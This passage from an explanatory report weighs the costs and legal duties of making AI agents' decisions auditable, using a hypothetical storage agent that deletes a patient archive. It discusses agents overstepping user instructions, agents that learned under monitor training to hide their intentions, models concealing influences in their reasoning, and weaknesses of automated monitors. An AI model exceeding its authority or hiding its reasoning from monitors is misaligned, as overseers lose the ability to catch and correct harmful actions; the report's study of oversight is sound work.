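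The calculation also assumes that somebody has already found the 100 critical actions among the 10,000. Anthropic's automated reviewer gives an idea of how hard that is, although it looks for a narrower category, dangerous actions that the user didn't authorise. Its fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A filter with that error rate would add about 840 harmless actions, or 210 hours, to the reviewers' workload. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, which would add only 10 hours. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and with such a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

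Suppose the filter works and the company can afford one reviewer, who examines 20 of the 100 critical actions. Choosing them at random gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agents go wrong, and the agents can't predict which actions will be examined. Random sampling works well for recurring faults. If five of the day's critical actions share a fault, the reviewer has a 68% chance of examining at least one of them. However, the reviewer has an 80% chance of missing a single bad deletion. Random sampling therefore suits audits after the fact much better than approvals, because it can't reliably protect an individual patient.

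Ranking by risk lets reviewers spend their time where harm is likely to be greatest. Existing products do a rough version of this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). OpenAI's Codex can let an agent work freely inside a closed environment and ask for approval only when an action would reach outside it. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve a whole plan and later the finished code.

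Reviewers who rely on a ranking will miss whatever the ranking method underrates. The archive was an old, idle volume with an unremarkable name, so it would probably have ranked near the bottom. Reviewers approving plans could miss it too, because "find unused volumes and delete them" sounds sensible. Yan's experiment also shows that even a good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions about the cases at the top.

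AI-assisted review can cover everything. In Anthropic's test, the human testers caught only 6 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had allowed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is a small gain from 1,053 human decisions, but the testers were clicking through prompts. The test doesn't show what a specialist would find in 15 minutes, and Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

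Replacing a human reviewer with an automated one loses some judgement about what people have agreed to. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The storage manager's instruction to "remove what is no longer in use" is similarly unclear about what the agent may delete.

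Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own account of what it is doing, because that account could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse at catching agents that overstepped. This is compatible with the finding that monitors usually detect more when they can read the chain of thought, since reasoning can reveal an intention that isn't visible in the action but can also make a bad action sound reasonable. Anthropic treats the two kinds of check as complementary.

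An AI model could also summarize each case for a human reviewer. If a good summary cut the review from 15 minutes to three, reviewing all 100 actions would take five hours instead of 25, and one person could do it. That person would depend on what the summary included, much as the grid operator would have depended on those fluent single sentences. Summaries would be safer if they listed facts the reviewer could check quickly, such as the date of the last backup, and left out the argument for the action.

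A company can combine these methods. Its one reviewer might spend 15 of the 20 daily reviews on the highest-ranked actions and five on random picks from the rest, which would show over time what the ranking misses. The company could also plant an occasional bad request, as Anthropic did, to test whether the reviewer still notices. No person would examine the other 80 critical actions each day, so the company would have to rely on technical limits for those, such as a grace period before any deletion takes effect.

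## What transparency costs in performance

Reviewers' time is only part of what a company pays to understand its agent. People who argue about whether transparency is too expensive often have different costs in mind:

- A simpler model that people can follow may make more mistakes.
- Readable reasoning takes computing and time to write, and more to read.
- A developer who leaves the reasoning text out of training, to keep it honest, gives up whatever that training would have improved.
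- An action that waits for review happens later.

Measuring one of these drawbacks gives little information about the others, and they don't all affect the same people. The developer gives up the training gain, the company pays for the computing, and a patient may suffer from a mistake or a delay.

### Rudin's argument

The oldest dispute is over whether transparent models are less accurate. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart that showed learning methods becoming less accurate as they became easier to understand, from neural networks to decision trees. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected in 2019 that the chart was not based on data. She argued that for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past convictions, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

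Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On data from one Florida county, three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict another arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences.

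Rudin argues that a simple model can perform about as well as a complex one, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Analysts who understand their model can also spot and correct errors in the data, which may make the simple model better in the end.

Rudin's argument fits part of the storage agent's job well. A company could put each volume's idle time, connections and number of copies in a table, and a rule such as "delete only if idle for six months, detached and copied elsewhere" would probably do nearly as well as a neural network. But the company uses an agent because much of the job is reading labels and managers' notes, working out what "no longer in use" covers, and writing commands. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do all that, so the argument doesn't extend to the agent as a whole. It could still apply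 to single decisions that someone can turn into yes-or-no questions.

### A decision tree made of questions

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, tried this for text. An ordinary decision tree sorts cases by numbers in a table, for example by asking whether a volume has been idle for more than 180 days. In their Agentic Classification Tree, each branching point is a question in plain language, and a language model answers it. One of their tasks was to tell tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis using patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The method builds the tree as follows:

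1. It starts with a question that gives nothing away: does this example belong to the positive class?
2. A language model answers yes or no for each training example, which splits the examples into two groups.
3. The program measures how mixed the two groups are.
4. The language model compares examples that the question sorted correctly with ones it sorted wrongly, and describes how they differ.
5. The model uses this feedback to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 rewrites, the program keeps the version that gave the least mixed groups.
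6. The program repeats the process within each group until the tree is two to four questions deep. Each end point then predicts whichever class was more common there.

The measure of mixing is called Gini impurity. For a group $D$ in which a share $p_k$ of the examples belongs to class $k$,

$$\text{Gini}(D) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The program averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size. Suppose half of 100 volumes are safe to delete. The impurity starts at $1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$. If a question splits the volumes into two groups of 50, one with 40 safe volumes and the other with 10, each group has an impurity of $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.32$.

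In the tuberculosis example, the opening question scored 0.495. The first rewrite asked about severe symptoms such as coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever, and scored 0.470. The second asked only about coughing up blood and scored 0.468. A single question therefore separated the patients poorly, and the tree depends on combining several.

The table compares the best version of the tree on each task with three alternatives. The figures for the tree and for prompting are averages over four small language models. BERT is an older neural network that the researchers trained on each task. It gives no readable reasons.

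| Task | Question tree | Prompting with worked examples | Ordinary tree on word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 72.8% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 90.3% |
| Spam emails | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules | 93.4% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| Bank customers about to leave | 65.2% | 54.1% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 95.2% | 66.8% | 90.2% |

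Grari and colleagues emphasise that the tree beat prompting by 4.7 percentage points on average. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between ways to use a language model, but it slightly overstates the tree's advantage because the researchers picked its best settings for each task after seeing the test results. The comparison with BERT is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost to transparency. The tree was almost as accurate as BERT on spam and more accurate on film reviews, but 17.5 points worse on the medical task. Even with the best of the four models, it reached 82.3% on that task, 8 points behind BERT. BERT is also a different model, so isolating the tree's effect would require training the same language model on the task without a tree.

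The bank task is relevant to Rudin's claim because the researchers made its short texts from a table. A complex method that combines many trees scored 56.7%, worse than the single ordinary tree, which supports the claim. BERT did better than both, which counts against it. But all these methods worked from the text rather than the original columns, so the task is only a rough test of the claim.

The tree is also less transparent than it looks. An auditor can read the path that led to a decision, but nobody can read how the language model answered the question at each step. The auditor can still check each answer separately, though some are harder to verify than others. Anyone can verify the answer to "Does the description mention coughing up blood?" but not to "Might a former patient still need this volume?" Errors also accumulate along the path. If the model answers each of three questions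 correctly 95% of the time, the tree follows the right path only $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time.

The storage company could put such a tree between its agent and the delete command. This would be cheap, since a tree for the medical task cost between about $1 and $36 to build, depending on the model and settings. But the tree's questions come from past examples, so if none of those involved an archive from a closed clinic, the tree would be unlikely to include a question about one.

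### The monitorability tax

A company that needs an agent's full abilities can keep the language model and pay for reasoning that is easier to read. To measure this cost, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, the largest with roughly 100 times the compute of the smallest, then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they were equally capable.

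A small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned briefly. This is probably because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything.

OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for two related drawbacks of choosing a small model over a large one. The small model needs more computing to match the large model at low effort. With that same amount of computing, the large model could reason for longer and be somewhat more capable, but it would be much harder to monitor. OpenAI describes this difference in capability as small.

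OpenAI's comparison left out how long each model takes. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses 1 unit and writes 15,000. The small model needs 50% more computing, and even if it writes each token five times as fast, it takes three times as long to finish. The delay hardly matters for an agent that clears out old disks overnight, but it would matter for one that talks to customers.

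OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern well. It also measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, the fields it had trained the models on, so we don't know whether the small model would be nearly as good at interpreting a manager's vague note. The trade also works only where the large model would have run at low effort, because a company that needs the large model's best performance can't get it from a smaller one.

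A person or an automated monitor also has to read the longer reasoning. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on all the work its GPT-6 Astra model does with tools for customers, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this comes "with significant compute cost".

The tax may also rise. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models do more without written reasoning as their basic training improves. Developers track that training with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

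$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Basic training mainly aims to lower perplexity, so developers can't avoid this effect just by rejecting unusual designs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also found that lower perplexity improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought reveals. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

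### What developers give up by leaving the reasoning alone

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much performance developers lose by not training the reasoning text. They lose some, since a little training against a monitor made OpenAI's agents more capable before further training taught them to hide their intentions. Training the reasoning text could also make it shorter, and so cheaper. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning shows why developers might still choose not to train it.

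Training a model to write clearly can also make it less accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first rewarded a strong model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers then trained the strong model, the prover, alongside a much weaker verifier that learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They rewarded the prover sometimes for convincing the verifier of a correct solution and sometimes for convincing it of a wrong one. The solutions it wrote in the first case became easier for people to check, but the prover was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone.

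This work is now mostly of historical interest for agents. It used problems with known answers, so researchers could tell which solutions were wrong. It made solutions easier to check but did not show whether they reflected the model's real reasons.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to train the reasoning without a monitor for the model to outwit. They reward reasoning $C$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$, as measured by their mutual information:

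$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested the method on three models whose training had made their reasoning less revealing. One was trained to shorten its reasoning, one was trained against a monitor, and one was trained on invented documents. All three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

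If the results hold for larger models, developers may be able to train the reasoning and still trust it. But the reward is for predicting the output, which isn't the same as explaining it. For example, "I will now delete the old volume" perfectly predicts the storage agent's next command but doesn't mention the quota.

### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can avoid the cost of written reasoning by having the model reason without words. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this work, defines such reasoning as deduction through a model's internal continuous representations instead of through text. Normally, a model turns its final activation $h_t$ into a token $c_t$, and only the token goes back in as the next input. In a latent chain of thought, the activation itself goes back in:

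$$\text{text: } x_{t+1} = E(c_t), \quad c_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{vectors: } x_{t+1} = h_t,$$

where $E$ looks up the numbers that stand for a token. Some versions adjust $h_t$ slightly first. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information, and a list of thousands of numbers can carry far more, so the model needs fewer steps.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared versions of a small Llama model with a billion parameters. CODI and SIM-CoT both train a model to reason in vectors, and SIM-CoT also trains each vector to match one written step.

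| How the model reasons | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| In text | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| In vectors (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Not at all before answering | 25.5% | 68.3% |

On mathematics problems, reasoning in vectors gave most of the benefit of written reasoning in fewer steps. On common-sense questions, the model did best when it answered immediately, and readable reasoning lowered its score by more than 5 percentage points. Many critical actions, such as deleting an idle volume, may be more like common-sense questions than mathematics.

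The loss to readers was smaller than one might expect. Ferreira and colleagues trained the models to rely on hints, then tested which monitors could detect when a hint had changed the answer. A probe on the model's activations as it gave its answer worked well for every kind of reasoning. Monitors that read the text matched the probe on mathematics, where the written steps could lead to a different number from the one in the answer. On common-sense questions, the text rarely showed such a mismatch. Translating the vectors back into words and training a monitor on the result closed the gap on mathematics but not on the other questions.

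This offers some reassurance to an auditor who can examine a model's activations and already suspects a particular influence, but little to one who has only the records or who needs to read the reasoning to find out what to suspect. The models were also tiny by current standards.

Leading developers are not known to have replaced the written chain of thought altogether. OpenAI has gone part of the way with Astra, which still writes its reasoning but also uses a looped design, as Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports. Looping, also called recurrent depth, reuses some layers between tokens. A looped model's effective depth, the number of layers a calculation passes through before the next token, is

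$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \times L_{\text{loop}},$$

where $T$ is the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B, a small open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs them all four times, for an effective depth of 192.

Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, which would be a large saving for a company with many agents. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* found that Ouro was about as accurate with eight loops as with four on most tasks. With eight loops, however, its reasoning became less revealing on three of eight tasks when researchers told it to conceal what had influenced it. The smaller Ouro model's monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline, and looped models as a group were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar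 size or depth.

The reaction to Astra was much stronger than these results justify. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies could loop far more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, he also said that today's leading models, including Astra, are at most twice as deep as GPT-4.

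Researchers disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks Astra's reasoning is shorter because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. That can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's even at the same length. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra scored lower "across most output token lengths". Pachocki said in September that monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The study OpenAI published in November, which Pachocki co-wrote, also acknowledges that other causes matter, but it lists some architectural changes as a cause of better unwritten reasoning.

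Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much Astra loops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure of how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and recommends that companies disclose such information. A company choosing an agent could then weigh a lower price against the reasoning its auditors could no longer read.

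### When transparency pays

Delay is the easiest cost to estimate for the storage company. If an idle volume costs $40 a month, waiting a day for approval costs about $1.30. The same wait could be ruinous if an agent needs approval to shut out an intruder.

Suppose the company deletes 2,000 volumes a year. The figures below are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
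|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | Keeps 20 useless volumes that a better one would have removed, at $480 each | $9,600 |
| Longer reasoning | 50 cents of extra computing per deletion | $1,000 |
| Delay | One day per deletion | $2,700 |
| Reviewers' time | 15 minutes per deletion at $60 an hour | $30,000 |

The table has no separate row for the training that the developer gave up, because the company would notice the loss only as a less capable model.

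Consider first a company that pays only for the readable agent and investigates after something goes wrong. Suppose that once in five years the agent develops a fault that makes one deletion in 1,000 harmful, or two a year, until someone fixes it. After the first harmful deletion, the company has three plausible causes and no explanation. It guesses, and has a one in three chance of choosing the right remedy. That leaves an average of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 \approx 1.33$ further harmful deletions over the next year. With readable reasoning and a $5,000 investigation, suppose it finds the right cause 80% of the time, which leaves 0.4. If each harmful deletion causes a loss of $L$, transparency pays when

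$$0.2 \times (1.33 - 0.4) \times L > \$10{,}600 + 0.2 \times \$5{,}000,$$

or when $L$ is more than about $62,000.

This assumes that the less capable model is just as safe. The explanations prevent only about 0.19 harmful deletions a year, so if the readable agent destroyed one extra archive every five years, it would do more harm than the explanations prevented. The kind of mistake matters more here than overall accuracy, because wrongly keeping a volume costs $480 and wrongly deleting one costs $L$, but an accuracy score counts them equally.

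Requiring approval before every deletion is harder to justify. If reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, they prevent 0.2 a year for $32,700, which is worthwhile only if $L$ exceeds about $160,000. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's study, $L$ must exceed about $600,000.

The company should also compare both options with making deletions reversible. Keeping deleted volumes for 60 days in storage that costs a tenth as much would cost $16,000 a year. If someone always noticed the mistake within 60 days, keeping the volumes would prevent 0.4 losses a year and pay for itself once $L$ passed $40,000. For actions that can't be made reversible, the company has to rely on explanations, approvals or a technical block.

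The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a destroyed archive costs the company $20,000 in refunds and lost business, and the patients $100,000 in repeated tests and worse treatment. The $120,000 total is well above $62,000, so the readable agent is worth its price. But a company that counts only its own $20,000 will choose the cheaper, less readable agent unless it has to pay for the patients' losses too.

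## Legal duties and outside auditors' access

A government can change that choice by making the company pay for the patients' losses, or by requiring it to explain what its agent did even when the explanation isn't worth the cost to the company. Several laws already require such explanations. None of those discussed here requires a model whose inner workings a person can read, but some require the true reasons for a decision. A company that can't find those reasons may be unable to use the agent lawfully for that kind of decision.

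### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The Act calls whoever develops a system the provider and whoever uses it the deployer. Four of the Act's articles matter most for audits.

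| Article | What it requires | What the storage auditor would gain if it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Probably a record of the deletion, though the article doesn't list tool calls or approvals |
| 13, transparency to deployers | The provider must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions | A description of the agent's known limits and of any means it has of explaining its output |
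| 14, human oversight | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system | Someone with the power to stop the deletion, if there was time |
| 86, explanation to affected people | The deployer must explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it seriously affects | An account that the former patient could demand |

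The EU has postponed much of this. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date on which the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13 and 14, start to apply to Annex III systems. For high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

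Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Lawyers could disagree about whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

These dates may never apply to the storage company, because clearing out idle disks isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act classifies a system by its intended use, but an action is critical because of the harm it does, and a general-purpose agent can do severe harm in an unlisted use. In that case the patient would have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. Whoever is responsible for the data must normally notify the authorities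 within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and must document the facts, the effects and the remedy. These duties don't include explaining why the agent destroyed the data. The responsible party could also be hard to find, since the clinic has closed.

Even where the AI Act applies, such as to an agent that rejects job applicants, its logging duties do not guarantee that an auditor can trace a decision to its cause. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Other articles require companies to keep logs for at least six months. If the agent rejected someone because of a false note it had written in its memory eight months earlier, the company could lawfully have a log of the rejection but no log of the note.

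Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no test for this, such as a minimum share of planted errors that a reviewer must catch. In Anthropic's study, the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands could have stopped the agent at any time.

Article 86 also puts the duty on the party with less information. An employer that rents an agent may see only a summary of its reasoning, and can't examine the model's internal activity. Article 13 is meant to help by requiring the provider to describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", which allows for a system with no such ability. The employer could truthfully tell the applicant that an agent ranked the applications and that experience was the main criterion, without knowing why their application came last.

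### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR gives people a separate, older right to an explanation when a decision that a machine made alone significantly affects them. The leading ruling on what that right covers is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that showed her to have very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had evidently found the opposite.

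An Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought the company should give CK the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

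This standard comes from a case about credit scores, but it also suits agents well. A company couldn't meet it by handing over 50,000 tokens of chain of thought. A short summary would be enough only if it described what the system really did, so the words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The court's suggestion about changed data also resembles what auditors do when they edit an agent's input and rerun the agent.

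Decisions are harder to explain when an agent samples its outputs, because it may decide the same case differently each time. Suppose the operator used an agent that refused CK in 90 of 100 reruns with her real address and in 30 of 100 with a different one. The operator could tell her that her address made a refusal three times as likely, but couldn't promise that she would have got the contract with the other address. The judgment doesn't address such systems, and it's unclear whether a court would accept an answer in percentages as "intelligible".

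CK would also find it hard to expose a false but plausible explanation without a regulator or a judge. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to work out whether the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice pointed her to a separate right to see her own data and check that it is correct, and required the company to explain how the two conflicting results came about. The Court didn't give her the list of other people's scores.

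### What trade secrets can withhold

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law also denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Trade secrecy can therefore justify withholding a formula from CK, but not refusing to tell her anything.

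The arrangement assumes that the company has the information and that a judge could use it. That is reasonable for a credit formula, which fits on a page. But a phone company that rents its agent doesn't have the model's weights, and even if the developer supplied them, the judge couldn't find the reason for the refusal in billions of numbers. An order to rerun the agent with edited inputs would be much more useful.

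The ruling probably doesn't help the former patient. The right covers the use of someone's personal data to reach a result about them, and the storage agent may have destroyed the patient's file without ever reading it. If a manager clicked to approve the destruction, that could be a further obstacle, because the decision would no longer be the machine's alone. But the same court limited that argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender formally decides.

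### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, has required lenders that turn down an application to state their specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Failing to reach the required score doesn't count as a reason. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough.

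The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who passed or only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. With invented numbers:

| Factor | This applicant | Average applicant near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 |
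| Past repayments | 40 | 42 | 2 |

This lender would report length of employment first and income second.

The method works for a traditional scoring system because the system awards points for each factor, but an agent that reads two hundred pages of bank statements and letters has no table of points. The lender could ask the agent for its reasons, but a model's explanation often omits what influenced it. Rerunning the agent with changed details is a better source, although changing someone's income consistently across all those statements would take some care. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the rule, told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

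Regulation B comes closest of these rules to requiring interpretability, at least in the causal sense. It doesn't prescribe a type of model, but a lender that can't identify the factors behind a refusal can't comply. This is still a low standard for an audit. The lender would send the same letter, giving "income" as the reason, whether its agent misplaced a decimal point in a payslip or correctly read a low salary. The applicant might spot the mistake and complain, but the letter alone wouldn't reveal it. The rule also doesn't require the lender to check whether the agent misreads other people's payslips.

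### Canada's banks and Singapore's agents

Canada's rules are aimed at the institution rather than the customer. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It expects an institution to keep an inventory of its models, including AI models and those it buys from others, rate the risk of each, have someone other than the developers review them, and monitor them in use. The effort should be in proportion to the risk, and the guideline sets no fixed level of explainability for all models. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes banks and insurers as having under a year to prove how their AI makes decisions, which is somewhat stricter than what the guideline expects.

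A bank's agent might freeze a small firm's account on payday because the payments look like fraud. This would harm employees who never agreed to it, and a correction the following week could come too late for them to pay their rent. Under E-23, the supervisor could ask for the agent's risk rating, independent review and monitoring results, which are evidence of how the agent behaves in general. The guideline gives the firm no right to a reason, and the bank could have excellent paperwork without knowing why its agent froze this account. It is also harder to define "the model" when an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, instructions and memory. A bank that reviewed its agent in January may be running quite a different agent by June, even if the underlying model is the same.

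The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions before they deploy it. It also advises them to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions like permanently deleting data. It warns that approvers may come to trust an agent too much, and recommends checking whether their oversight works.

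This framework fits the storage agent best of all these texts. If the company had followed it, a manager would have seen the request before the archive disappeared. But if the screen had shown only "delete vol-7f, idle for seven months," the manager would have had no reason to refuse. People in Yan's experiment often approved unrequested actions even when the prompts were in plain language. The framework is also voluntary, so the patient couldn't sue the company simply for ignoring it, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

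### What METR could check

Most of these duties concern what a company must record or explain about its own system, but someone outside the company must be able to check those accounts. Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation. They can also demand its source code if the documentation and their tests don't settle whether the system complies. The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus has expanded the office's enforcement role. Private auditors have no comparable power and depend on what the company agrees to show them.

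METR's work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of access matter. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. Misalignment here means models acting on aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, and that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely to pervade them. It also argued that if some misalignment exists anyway, safeguards such as monitoring are likely to prevent a catastrophe.

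Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR (2026) had also doubted how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was when it reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March.

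People who agree that a model is safe only because it isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe need to reassess that judgment for each stronger model. A reassuring test result also means little if the assessment would pass most dangerous models too, and nobody knows how many it would pass. The same problem arises with a monitor that seldom detects a motive.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, the internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would conclude.

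METR has since had much more access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR took no payment for the assessment, which according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews.

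METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, under the agreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

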